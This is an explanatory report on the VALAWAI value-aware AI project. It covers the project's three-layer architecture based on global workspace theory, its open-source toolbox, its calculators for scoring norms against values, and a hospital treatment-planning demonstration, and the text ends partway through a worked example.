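# VALAWAI's value-aware AI architecture: its three layers, its software toolbox and its test applications

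## From global workspace theory to three layers of components

VALAWAI, short for "value-aware AI", is a European research project on AI systems that represent human values and use them to judge and explain behaviour. Its researchers propose an architecture, a general plan for dividing such a system into parts and connecting them, and publish an open-source toolbox for building on it. The Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) coordinates the project, and the European Innovation Council, an EU body that funds new technology, contributes €3,926,432 through its Pathfinder programme. The grant came under a 2021 call for proposals, and VALAWAI belongs to a group of Pathfinder projects called "Awareness Inside". By mid-2026 the project was approaching its final phase. According to the European Innovation Council, the remaining work was to consolidate the toolbox, validate value-aware AI in real-world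 settings and enlarge the community working on "value engineering".

In *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, the project's official EU record on CORDIS, the applicants define value-aware AI as AI that includes a component performing the same function as human moral consciousness. Such a component can acquire and maintain a system of values, use it to decide whether an action is morally acceptable, and consider its users' values to understand why they act as they do. The definition does not require the machine to have experiences. Osman's *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* turns this idea into an engineering plan. Engineers would give values a formal semantics, ensure that agents and groups of agents behave in line with them, and have the system explain its behaviour by reference to them. This goes beyond value alignment, the usual term for making an AI's behaviour agree with human values.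 For example, a program with a fixed list of forbidden words may behave acceptably without representing any values.

The project applies the idea to social media, social robots and medical decisions. Luc Steels, the AI researcher who wrote the proposal, explains his motives in a DeepSync interview, *Conscious Machines?*. He says that generative AI predicts text and images without understanding what they are about. He also draws on Marvin Minsky's "Society of Mind", a 1970s theory that a mind is a collection of interacting agents, but the architecture takes its main model from the neuroscience of consciousness.

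### The theory

*Neural Models*, a page of VALAWAI's documentation, traces that model back to blackboard systems, a kind of AI program that it dates to the late 1960s. In these systems, several specialised programs work on one problem and share a data structure, the blackboard. Each reads what the others have written there and adds its own partial hypothesis. In a speech recogniser, for instance, one program might propose sounds and another the words that those sounds could form. A central supervisor deals with contradictions and selects the hypotheses that deserve more attention.

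The psychologist Bernard Baars made this arrangement into a theory of consciousness in 1988. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) summarises the theory: the brain contains many local processors, and information in one of them becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely to the others. Baars grouped the processors into those for the past (memory), the present (the senses and attention) and the future (value systems, plans for movement and verbal report).

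VALAWAI adapts the global neuronal workspace (GNW), the neural mechanism that Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues proposed for the workspace in 1998. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, give the example of a driver who notices that the fuel-tank light is on. Many specialised modules in the driver's brain work in parallel and outside awareness, even on demanding tasks such as recognising a face or extracting the meaning of a word. Together they generate many possible interpretations of the scene. The driver can follow only one course of action, so the modules' outputs compete for a workspace that holds very little at a time. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) illustrates this competition with binocular rivalry, in which a person who sees a different picture with each eye is aware of one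 picture, then the other, but never both at once.

If the light wins, the workspace "ignites". A subset of its neurons suddenly becomes active together to represent the light, and the rest are inhibited. Mashour and colleagues report that brain activity with conscious perception diverges from activity without it about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, and that a subliminal stimulus evokes only a slow wave that decays. The workspace neurons broadcast the winning content back to the modules through long axons that reach across the cortex. The driver can now mention the light, remember it and look for a petrol station.

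Evidence from the brain supports the theory only in part. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 256 people against integrated information theory, a rival that locates consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. The results contradicted central predictions of both theories. The GNW predicts a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappears, but in the planned analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded one. The experiment tested the proposed biology and left the computational core of each theory largely untested. VALAWAI borrows only the functional plan, so the result has little effect on its design, but it still cannot cite the GNW as settled science.

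A workspace can also arise without anyone designing it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that it is poised to put into words, and that the same set carries the intermediate steps of its reasoning. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that set, the model misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but could still continue the passage in Spanish. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) stress that this structure emerged from training, although it lacks the self-sustaining activity of the brain's workspace. VALAWAI's engineers instead design their workspace by hand, as separate programs with explicit connections.

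### Three layers

VALAWAI keeps the modules and the workspace and adds a layer above them that monitors the workspace and reflects on values. The results of this reflection can re-enter the workspace and change what happens there. The team calls the extended model the reflective global neuronal workspace (RGNW). In software, each layer consists of separately deployed programs, called components, that exchange messages. VALAWAI defines the layers as follows.

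| Layer | What its components do | What governs them | What they can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Extract information from the environment and carry out tasks | Parameters | The outside world |
| C1 | Integrate information from C0 and make decisions | Norms | C0 components |
| C2 | Judge whether behaviour accords with values | Values | C0 and C1 components, and the connections between them |

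A C0 component may be a plain sensor or actuator, or something more advanced, such as a program that recognises emotions or plans a robot's movements. The team expects to take many of these ready-made from AI on Demand, a European platform for sharing AI software. C1 components are harder to reuse because decisions depend on the application. Norms govern these decisions. A norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires an action in a given context, such as "Do not suspend a user for a first offence".

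In C2, values replace the norms of C1 as the parameters of the components, which here are reflective. The team adds in VALAWAI's *C2* that something other than values could drive reflection in the same design. People select or specify the values by hand, offline, and VALAWAI leaves direct influence by users to future work. This falls well short of the project's own definition of value awareness, which includes the ability to acquire a value system. The documentation lists value acquisition among the capabilities that C2 requires, but under the present assumption a C2 component applies values that somebody has already settled. The people who configure the system still have to decide whether those are the right values and whose they are.

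VALAWAI also maps the layers onto the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow thinking (System 2), assigning C0 and C1 to System 1 and C2 to System 2. The fit is awkward because C1 weighs information and decides, which is more naturally called deliberative. The neuroscience also supports calling C1 deliberative. In the GNW, the modules work fast and in parallel, while the workspace handles one thing at a time and is where mental effort occurs. Dehaene and colleagues write that "coherent, thoughtful planning required a specific C1 architecture". The mapping is easier to accept as a comparison between C1 and C2, since C1 reaches decisions within its norms and C2 takes longer to assess whether those norms and decisions serve the values.

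### Data flow and control flow

Data flow, one of two kinds of connection between the layers, is the exchange of information, and the design allows it in every direction. C0 components can jointly select which features to pass up, C1 components can work together on a decision, and C2 components can share reflections with each other, receive information from the lower layers and send assessments back.

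Control flow is stricter. It occurs when one component changes another component's parameters, the pattern of connections or the outside world. Control over components runs only downwards, from C2 to C1 and C0, and from C1 to C0. Components in the same layer cannot control each other, so they have to coordinate by exchanging data. VALAWAI does not specify whether that coordination is central or distributed, but in the published toolbox a central program, the Master of VALAWAI, connects the components and routes their messages.

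Only C2 components can change the topology, the set of active connections. They can open or close the channels between C1 and C0 components, but the channels to and from C2 should stay open so that a change in topology can't hide the rest of the system from C2, which evaluates it. C1 and C2 must act on the outside world through C0's sensors and actuators, the only components that interact with it directly.

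Any component that controls something also needs a representation of it. A C1 component that adjusts a detector needs a description of the detector's parameters, which the detector may itself supply, and a C2 component that rewires the system needs a map of the wiring. The project's diagrams therefore show most control relations as two-way arrows, even where the control runs in one direction.

For example, in an online community that wants to keep out hate speech, one C0 component, a hate-speech detector, would score each post. A C1 component would apply the community's norms to the scores, and another C0 component would carry out the decision, such as suspending a user. If a C2 component found the results at odds with the value of fairness because the detector kept mistaking a minority dialect for abuse, it could intervene. VALAWAI's example of a remedy is to change the topology, with C2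 disconnecting the C1 component from this detector and connecting it to one that incorporates user feedback. This changes the information that reaches C1 but not the detectors or the norms.

C2 could also respond to the same situation in other ways. It could keep the existing connections and adjust the detector's parameters so that a post needs a higher score to be flagged. It could change the C1 component's behaviour, in effect by changing its norms, so that a human moderator must review a post before any suspension. Or it could simply send C1 an assessment of how badly recent decisions have served fairness. This last option relies on the team's assumption that greater awareness of values will influence behaviour. A person might well respond to such feedback, but a program will do so only if a developer has written it to use the assessment, and the general design does not require this.

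### How much of the theory carries over

VALAWAI's division into specialised modules and an integrating level comes from the GNW, as does the two-way traffic between them. The link to the workspace itself is weaker. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast the theory's architecture, in which all modules pool their information in one shared space, with a "pairwise" architecture, in which modules communicate with one another directly. VALAWAI's data flow permits such direct messages. In *Neural Models* the team does assume a winner-takes-all competition among the modules, which could be built either as a blackboard with a supervisor or as a self-organising system without a centre. But the definition of the C1 layer includes neither the competition nor these designs. C1 components must integrate information and make decisions under norms, but there may be several of them, and they need no capacity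 limit or broadcast. A developer could therefore follow every rule of the architecture and build a system without a global workspace in Baars's sense.

VALAWAI openly departs from the GNW at the bottom layer, C0, where it requires no complex processing and leaves that to C1. Dehaene and colleagues, by contrast, place most of human intelligence in unconscious processing, including evaluating chess positions and weighing evidence for a decision. The difference is smaller in practice, because VALAWAI classes a face recogniser, which is a complex program, as C0.

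VALAWAI credits C0 and C1 to a 2011 work by Dehaene and co-authors, probably the chapter by Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache, *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access*. However, the full set of labels matches the scheme that Dehaene and colleagues set out in 2017, where C0 is unconscious processing, C1 is global availability and C2 is self-monitoring. By self-monitoring they mean a system's knowledge of its own workings, which does not involve moral values. Their examples are a person's degree of confidence in a decision and the realisation, just after responding, that the response was wrong.

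A component can fit one meaning of C2 without fitting the other. A hate-speech detector that attaches a well-founded estimate of its own reliability to each verdict does some of what the neuroscientists call C2, although VALAWAI would class it as a C0 component. A program that calculates how far a set of norms promotes equality belongs in VALAWAI's C2 even if it cannot estimate its own errors. The two meanings are still related. Dehaene and Naccache describe a self-monitoring system as one that evaluates how likely its own states are to reach a goal, which is close to evaluating them against a value. VALAWAI also requires a controlling component to represent what it controls, which gives the system as a whole some information about itself.

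Dehaene and colleagues call C1 and C2 "orthogonal dimensions" and argue that each can occur without the other. People can report what they perceive while misjudging how accurate they are, and they cannot report some of their self-monitoring. VALAWAI instead puts C2 on top of C1 and gives it authority over the layers below. That may be a sensible way to build software, but it is the project's own decision, and findings about self-monitoring in the brain lend it little support.

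Global workspace theory already had a place for values. Baars counted value systems among the processors that the workspace serves, and VALAWAI's *Neural Models* lists value judgement among the functions that a C0 module might perform. A separate layer for values therefore needs its own justification, which the team takes from moral psychology. It cites Jonathan Haidt's 2013 work and a 2001 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues for the view that moral judgement is partly direct intuition and partly explicit reasoning. On this argument, a system that only integrates information and decides would lack the explicit reasoning.

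If the psychology is right, it gives a reason to build systems that can do both. It does not show that the reasoning should sit in a separate layer above the decisions and control them, since two processes can equally well run side by side or compete. An imaging study can show that different moral problems engage the brain differently, but not that a program which scores norms against a formal definition of fairness does what people do when they reflect. Haidt's account also fits the design poorly, because he argues that moral reasoning mostly supplies justifications for verdicts that intuition has already reached. A C2 layer modelled on that account would be better at explaining the system's behaviour than at correcting it.

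## The open-source toolbox and its calculators for judging norms

The toolbox that implements this design is a catalogue of twenty components that developers can download, run separately and combine. VALAWAI's *Component Specification* gives the common rules and illustrates them with a C0 component that turns speech into text. The developer of such a component publishes its source code on GitHub and packages it for Docker, which runs a program in a container with the software it needs. VALAWAI distributes most components under GPLv3, a licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires any version they distribute to carry the same terms.

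Each component also comes with a file that describes its messages in AsyncAPI, a standard machine-readable format. The speech component's file lists one channel for receiving audio and another for publishing the text, the detected language and an accuracy figure. Another channel lets other components change its settings, such as the default language. Channel names include the word "data" or "control", following the architecture's distinction between data flow and control flow.

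About half the components could serve many applications, judging by their descriptions in VALAWAI's *C0* and *C1* and the corresponding list for C2. The rest belong to the project's medical and social media work.

| Layer | Usable in many applications | Built for one application |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Email sensor, email actuator, text interface, interface to the Furhat robot | Patient treatment interface, preprocessing of Twitter posts, topic detection in Twitter posts |
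| C1 | Language-model dialogue manager, language-model email replier | Treatment protocol checker, scorer that matches Twitter posts to a user's preferences |
| C2 | Alignment calculator, Shapley calculator, value compatibility calculator, language-model reflection | Four treatment valuators, detector of moral foundations in posts about immigration |

VALAWAI's *Demonstrations* presents two complete applications, a treatment planner for doctors and an email assistant. In the email assistant, C0 components fetch and send the mail, a C1 component writes the replies, and a C2 analyser checks whether a reply is consistent with a value. That analyser is missing from the published catalogue. Neither application demonstrates the three calculators, although they are the most general value-reasoning tools in the set.

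### How the Master of VALAWAI connects components

The Master of VALAWAI (MOV) connects components, so they don't need information about how the others work. For example, when a developer starts the speech component while the MOV is already running, the component first sends the MOV a registration message with its layer, name and version and the full text of its message description. The MOV validates this information, stores it in a database and, if the component has a channel for receiving confirmation, confirms the registration.

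The MOV then compares the new component's message formats with those of the components it has already registered. If one component publishes messages that another can receive, the MOV creates a connection between their channels. It turns the connection on automatically if the two components are of different types. Once the connection is on, the MOV subscribes to the sender's channel and republishes each message on the receiver's. The messages travel through RabbitMQ, a program that queues and delivers them, so the components can run on different machines.

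Two components can accept the same format but expect different content. One that expects a patient's complaint and another that expects a film review might both accept plain text, and the speech component would then feed both. The unwanted connection has to be switched off. VALAWAI's *Web user interface* describes how a person can do this by hand, and C2 components can do it by sending the MOV a message.

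A C2 component can declare a special channel to receive copies of other components' messages, which it uses to evaluate what the rest of the system is doing. Each copy includes the content, the time, the sender, the receiver and the connection number. The MOV sends only copies that match the format the C2 component has declared, so a component written to read text will not detect a problem in the audio. The toolbox lets a C2 component disable a connection, but the developer must write the test that decides when to do so. In VALAWAI's sample code, that test is a commented-out placeholder.

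According to VALAWAI's *Modify topology connection*, a request to change a connection contains only the connection's number and the action (enable, disable or remove). It doesn't identify the sender, so unless a developer adds a check elsewhere, the rule that only C2 components may change the topology seems to depend on everyone following it.

When the speech component shuts down, it sends its identifier to the MOV, which deletes all of the component's connections. A component that crashes may never send this message, but a user can then remove the component through the web interface.

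VALAWAI acknowledges that this central design "introduces a single point of failure". If the MOV stops, the components may keep running, but they can no longer exchange messages. Spreading the components over several machines does not help, since all messages still pass through the MOV. VALAWAI's *Robot Operating System (ROS2)* presents an alternative based on an established framework in which components discover each other without a central program. The team suggests that it could replace the MOV in complex robotic applications.

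### Routing without competition

The MOV, as documented, forwards every message that arrives on an enabled connection to all the receivers that the topology specifies. In the theory and in VALAWAI's own model, the modules' outputs compete and one wins, but the MOV does not rank messages by importance or suppress the less important ones. If two hate-speech detectors disagree about a post, a C1 component connected to both receives both verdicts and has to reconcile them itself. The MOV also delivers a message only where the format fits, whereas the brain's workspace broadcasts its content widely.

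The ROS 2 version works similarly, connecting components that publish and subscribe to the same topic. No component in the catalogue has the task of choosing among the outputs of competing modules either. Documentation can lag behind code, so this does not prove that the software has no selection mechanism, though it would be odd for the documentation to omit something so central to the theory. A developer who wants competition can write a C1 component that picks a winner, or a C2 component that switches channels on and off. The MOV as described is a message router with monitoring, so any value awareness has to come from what the C2 components compute.

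### Tax norms in a simulated society

The three general C2 calculators use methods that two researchers at CSIC's AI institute developed with funding from other projects. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) introduced the main ideas, and *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) extended them. Both papers use a simulated society of 200 agents, who each start with a random wealth between 0 and 100. The simulation ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. In every round the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the agents get all of it back. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying.

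Four norms govern this society. The first sets the tax rate for each wealth group, and the second sets each group's share of the fund. The third sets the probability of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50%, and the fourth sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax. Together the norms have twelve adjustable numbers, and the task is to find the values of these numbers that best promote a given moral or social value.

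A computer can do this only if someone first defines the value numerically. Such a definition, the value semantics, is a function *f* that gives every state of the society a score from −1 (strongly opposed to the value) to +1 (strongly in favour). For equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1:

*f*(equality) = 1 − 2 × Gini index

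By fairness they mean that evaders should end up poor:

*f*(fairness) = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The value alignment score of a set of norms *N* is the average score of the states in which the society ends up under those norms. With *m* simulated runs that end in states *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, the formula is:

Algn(*N*, *v*) = [*f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂) + … + *f*(*s*ₘ)] / *m*

Montes and Sierra simulated 500 runs of ten rounds for each candidate set of norms. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random candidates, combines the better ones and repeats. They also searched for norms that promote both values at once. To score these, they multiplied the scores for the two values and made the product negative if both were negative, so that two failures would not count as a success. The table gives the alignment scores. The first row describes the society as it starts,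 and the last row describes the norms that maximize the lower of the two scores.

| Norms chosen to maximise | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms for equality tax every group at between 20% and 35% and return fairly similar shares. Wealth becomes almost uniform, but in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders finish as the richest agents. The norms for fairness take 1% from the poorest group and about 70% from the two richest, then give the poorest only 2% of the fund and the middle group 42%. Under both sets of norms, an evader has roughly a 45% chance of being caught each round, so hardly any escape for ten rounds. But under the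 fairness norms, an evader caught in one of the two richest groups loses everything, because the tax and fine together exceed its wealth, and it falls into the poorest group, which receives almost nothing.

Many honest agents also end up poor, but this doesn't affect the fairness score, which depends only on where the evaders are. The poorest group always has 40 members, and even with a perfect score, 30 of them are law-abiding. A reader who saw only the score of 0.93 might think the taxes were fair in the ordinary sense.

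Scores higher than 0.95 and 0.93 may also be possible. The search was set to stop once a candidate passed 0.9, and a genetic algorithm cannot guarantee the best solution anyway.

### Crediting individual norms

An alignment score belongs to a whole set of norms. To find out how much each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a norm *i* in a set of *n* norms, it is:

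φ(*i*) = Σ [*k*! (*n* − *k* − 1)! / *n*!] × [Algn(*M* with *i*, *v*) − Algn(*M*, *v*)]

The sum runs over every selection *M* of the other norms, including the empty one, and *k* is the number of norms in *M*. This amounts to adding the norms one at a time, recording how much the score changes when norm *i* is added, and averaging that change over every possible order.

An invented example with two norms, A and B, shows the arithmetic. Four simulated runs under both norms end in states that score 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the alignment is the average, 0.6. With neither norm it is −0.1, with A alone 0.2 and with B alone 0.1. Adding A first raises the alignment from −0.1 to 0.2, a gain of 0.3. Adding it second, after B, raises the alignment from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5. A's Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.4. The same steps give B gains of 0.2 and 0.4 and a Shapley value of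 0.3. The two Shapley values add up to 0.7, the whole improvement from −0.1 to 0.6.

"Neither norm" needs a definition, because a tax system must have some tax rate. Montes and Sierra set an absent norm's numbers to a baseline, chosen so that the society never changes if all the norms are at baseline. In the tax model, the baseline is zero tax, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no fine. The score with no norms is therefore the starting state's score.

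For the equality norms, the tax rates have a Shapley value of 0.50 and the other three norms have values between 0.01 and 0.07. Montes and Sierra conclude that collecting the taxes is what narrows the gap between rich and poor. But the redistribution norm scores only 0.03 partly because the baseline is exactly equal shares, and the best shares for equality are already close to that. The low value means that departing from equal shares adds little to equality, not that redistribution is unimportant.

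For fairness, detection (0.46), redistribution (0.45) and fines (0.42) matter about equally, and tax rates matter less (0.19). For the two values combined, the tax rates have a Shapley value of 0.00 to two decimals. They may still matter, because a norm that helps in some combinations and harms in others can average out to zero. Montes and Sierra checked for this and found that adding a norm can lower the score in every set except the equality set. The four published values for the combined case sum to 0.83, but the theory requires 0.88, a larger gap than rounding can explain.

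Each additional norm doubles the number of combinations the calculation must simulate, from 16 with four norms to 1,024 with ten.

### Compatibility between values

The third calculator measures how well a set of norms serves several values at once. Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree *d* under a set of norms if the norms score at least *d* on every one of them. The highest such degree is simply the lowest of the scores:

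*d*(max) = minimum of Algn(*N*, *v*) over all values *v*

The equality norms, with scores of 0.95 and −0.28, thus have a compatibility of −0.28. The norms that maximise compatibility reach 0.74, barely above the 0.71 of the norms optimised for the combined score, but they are considerably less fair. Montes and Sierra concede that this may not be much of an improvement.

VALAWAI's *Value compatibility calculator* reverses the definition of the measure, using scores of at most *d* and taking the maximum instead of the minimum. Under that formula, the equality norms would have a compatibility of 0.95, even though they work against fairness. This is probably an error in the documentation, but it would be wise to test the component on a case with a known answer before using it.

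### What the calculators need

VALAWAI's *Alignment calculator* and *Shapley calculator* both require a developer to supply a model of the system and a semantics function for the value. The model and function are easy to write for a tax game. For an online community, the developer would need to simulate how people react to moderation, and any error in the simulation would affect the scores. Even the tax model leaves out deterrence, which matters to real tax authorities, because its evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, regardless of the fine. Montes and Sierra simplified the agents on purpose, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents make decisions.

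The method also judges norms entirely by their outcomes. Montes and Sierra contrast this with earlier work by Serramià and colleagues, in which the designer states directly how far each norm supports each value. Simulation can expose norms that sound good but work badly. But a score based on the final state ignores what happens on the way there, so a society that passes through destitution can score as well as one that doesn't. Montes and Sierra note that one could instead use the average or minimum score of all the states along the path.

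In an earlier version of the model, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, represented each value as a particular agent's preferences between states of the world, then discussed how to combine the preferences of a group. They point out that the result can depend on the order in which one combines people and values. The toolbox's calculators instead take a finished semantics function from the designer, so any disagreement about what fairness means has to be settled before the calculation begins.

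The calculations do not need VALAWAI's architecture. Montes's *ValAlgn* provides them as an ordinary Python package, without layers or a MOV. The tax results therefore support the method for judging norms, but they do not show whether a system works better when a C2 component applies it.

### Measuring whether information is used

One way to approach that question is to measure whether a C2 component's output affects the rest of the system. The MOV's connection map shows only which components can receive a message, and a receiver may not use what it gets. In *Notes on Measures for Information Access in Neuroscience and AI Systems*, Prevedello, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues propose measuring actual use with conditional mutual information. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the official project report for the period to March 2025, lists this measure among VALAWAI's quantitative measures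 of awareness, along with norm alignment and users' own perceptions. Awareness here means that information is available for reasoning and controlling action.

The measure starts from uncertainty. Suppose one already knows the output of a topic detector and wants to predict the score that a recommender will give to a post. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which the output of a moral-values detector would further reduce the uncertainty about that score. If the moral detector only repeats what the topic detector has already revealed, or if the recommender ignores it, the measure is zero. Let *X* be the moral detector's output, *Y* the recommender's score and *Z* the topic detector's output. With *H* for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and a vertical bar for "once one knows", the formula is:

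*I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = *H*(*Y* | *Z*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*)

Prevedello and colleagues used 171,067 tweets to test the measure on a simulated recommender with components from all three layers. The recommender compared each tweet with a user's preferred topics and moral values, and the researchers varied the weight of the moral values from 0 to 1. The measure was zero at a weight of 0, rose with the weight, and fell when they added noise to the moral detector's output. At weights of 0.5 and 0.7 it was not much lower than at 1, where the recommender ignores topics. The researchers suggest that designers could use such results to choose a weight that uses moral information without sacrificing the rest.

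The researchers built the recommender and set the weight themselves, so these results mainly confirm that the measure responds as it should. The measure does not show whether the moral information is correct or whether the system uses it well. In the simulation, scores were highest for users with the most extreme moral profile, and a recommender that used the moral detector to show people only posts they already agreed with could score very well.

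## Hospital treatment decisions

VALAWAI's medical application concerns how intensively doctors should treat a patient, often near the end of life. Hospital del Mar in Barcelona has more than 1,600 healthcare protocols, written instructions that specify who does what and when. The project's researchers and the hospital's doctors chose the Therapy Intensity Level scale, known as NIT, because it was likely to raise ethical conflicts. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues) reports that a working group at the hospital designed the scale in 2019–2020, adapting one from the Rogers Memorial Veterans Hospital.

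Staff agree on a level with the patient or the patient's representative, and they can change it during care. Each level has norms about treatment, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and admission to intensive care.

| NIT level | Main aim | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prolong survival | No limits |
| 2A | Long-term survival | Everything except CPR |
| 2B | Long-term survival | Semi-critical care and some intensive therapies, but no CPR |
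| 3 | Intermediate | Further tests and non-invasive treatment, but no CPR, intensive care or semi-critical care |
| 4 | Control symptoms | Palliative care, without further tests, CPR, intensive care or semi-critical care |
| 5 | Comfort and dignity at the end of life | Comfort measures only |

A program can check a treatment against these norms without representing any values. As its values, the team uses four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Autonomy means respecting the choices of patients who are able to make them. Beneficence means doing the patient as much good as possible, and non-maleficence means avoiding or minimizing harm. Justice means treating patients fairly and sharing benefits and burdens equitably.

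The principles have no fixed order of importance. Surgery for a serious illness, for example, serves beneficence but always does some short-term harm and carries some risk. A doctor has to weigh the benefit against the harm and risk in each case, and may reasonably operate if the risk is low and the benefit almost certain.

### Case #4

The hospital's records did not contain the data needed for reasoning about values, so the doctors began compiling a corpus of cases. For each case they record the patient's condition, the action taken, what changed, and whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of seven values. These are the four principles, one hospital value (cost efficiency) and two patient values (control of symptoms and a better quality of life). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the patient's values overlap with the principles, so a simple total would count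 some benefits twice.

The patient in Case #4 was a 73-year-old who entered the hospital at NIT 4. The patient had complex chronic disease, high frailty, mild to moderate cognitive decline, no social support and less than six months to live, but could still manage most daily activities. The treating doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to make the patient more comfortable, though the doctors who recorded the case did not consider this useful.

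In their judgement, the catheter promoted autonomy, beneficence, symptom control and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency. They also noted that it did not fit the assigned level, which should have been NIT 3.

### A plan in the demonstration

VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment Planner Demonstration* simulates how the software would handle a treatment plan, using fictional patients. VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI* states that the interface is not for actual clinical use.

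Suppose a doctor enters the plan from Case #4. In the C0 interface, the doctor adds the patient and their current status, selects the action, and states what status to expect after the treatment. The Master of VALAWAI, the toolbox's message router, passes the plan on. A C1 component, the NIT Protocol Manager, checks each action and returns one of three verdicts:

- ALLOW, if the action complies with the protocol.
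- DENY, if the action violates it.
- UNKNOWN, if data are missing, the action is new or the protocol is ambiguous.

For the catheter at NIT 4, the verdict should be DENY if the component applies the scale as the doctors did. Four C2 components, one for each principle, then score the plan from −1 to 1. The doctor sees these scores as bars extending left or right of zero.

The demonstration starts the layers one at a time. With only C0 running, the doctor can enter a plan but gets no feedback. Starting C1 adds the verdicts, and starting C2 adds the scores. Because the components are separate, a hospital could add value scores to a working system without rebuilding it.

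The demonstration uses only a small part of the architecture. The C1 component and the four C2 components each connect to C0, and VALAWAI describes no connection between C2 and C1. The C2 components inform the doctor through C0. They are not shown changing C1's norms or the topology, although the architecture gives them control over both. If the protocol checker kept allowing treatments that scored badly on beneficence, nothing in the demonstration would correct it. This restraint is sensible in a hospital, where few people would want software to rewrite a protocol on its own, but it leaves the C2 components doing much the same job as a C1 component that calculates scores.

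The feedback also lacks detail. The tool gives a verdict on each action but scores values for the whole plan, so a doctor who proposes four actions cannot tell which of them lowered a score. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* says that the tool will suggest which actions are recommended "and why". The messages in the demonstration contain the treatment's identifier, the name of the action or value, and the verdict or score, but have no field for a reason.

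### When to break the protocol

VALAWAI defines DENY to mean that an action "must not be performed", and elsewhere on the same page adds "under any circumstances". But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the system to help doctors decide when to follow a protocol and when to break it. Taken literally, DENY leaves doctors no such decision to make, however good the value scores are.

In Case #4, the catheter was outside NIT 4, but the doctors thought the patient should have been at NIT 3. A mismatch between an action and a level can mean that the action is wrong, that the level is wrong, or that the patient is an exception. DENY treats every mismatch as a wrong action. The value scores would not settle the question either, since the catheter promoted two of the four principles and demoted the other two, but they would give the doctor and the patient something definite to discuss.

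Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues answer such worries by saying that they "do not make statements about what is right and wrong". The system reports how far an action agrees with each value, and the medical staff judge how much each value matters and decide. This fairly describes the C2 scores, which the system does not combine into a single recommendation, but it does not fit the word DENY or the plan in *Medical Protocols* to suggest recommended actions. The demonstration does not appear to block a denied action, so the conflict is mainly in the wording. A verdict such as "outside NIT 4" would give the doctor the same information and leave the decision open.

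The team also wants to help managers revise the protocols, and proposes a rule for judging norms from judgements of actions. If an action promotes a value in some context, a norm that permits the action there also promotes the value, a norm that requires it promotes the value at least as strongly, and a norm that forbids it demotes the value. If the action demotes the value, these effects are reversed. By this rule, a norm forbidding the catheter for patients like the one in Case #4 would promote non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency, and demote the other four values.

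The rule leaves out what the doctor would do instead. Forbidding a slightly harmful procedure does not serve non-maleficence if the alternative is to leave the patient in pain. The norm calculators described earlier avoid this problem because they simulate what happens under a set of norms. For whole medical protocols, Osman plans to use a multi-objective Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each state an action could lead to and scores the action separately for each value. Such a model could account for alternatives and later consequences if someone can estimate the probabilities.

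### Scoring benefit and harm

All of these plans depend on turning the principles into numbers. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues follow the bioethicist Robert Veatch in dividing the principles into two kinds. Beneficence and non-maleficence are consequence-based, so an action agrees with them if its results do. Autonomy and justice are duty-based, so an action agrees with them only if it is morally acceptable in itself.

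For a consequence-based value *V*, the score compares the patient's state before the action, *C*, with the state after it, *C*′:

align(*a*, ⟨*C*, *C*′⟩, *V*) = *f*(*C*, *C*′)

The action *a* does not appear on the right-hand side, because only its consequences count. The state consists of criteria such as frailty, expected survival, discomfort and independence in daily life. A function *g* scores the change in each criterion, and another function, *G*, turns the total into the final score:

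*f*(*C*, *C*′) = *G*( Σ *g*(*cᵢ*, *c*′*ᵢ*) )

Both functions can differ between values, and *g* can also differ between criteria. In the simplest version the team suggests, *g* is the old number minus the new one and *G* leaves the sum unchanged, so a fall in a number counts as an improvement. This suits discomfort and frailty, but the scale for independence in daily life rises as the patient gets better, so it would have to be reversed first.

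Take an invented patient whose discomfort and frailty are measured from 0 to 1, where lower is better. A treatment reduces discomfort from 1 to 0 but raises frailty from 0.5 to 1:

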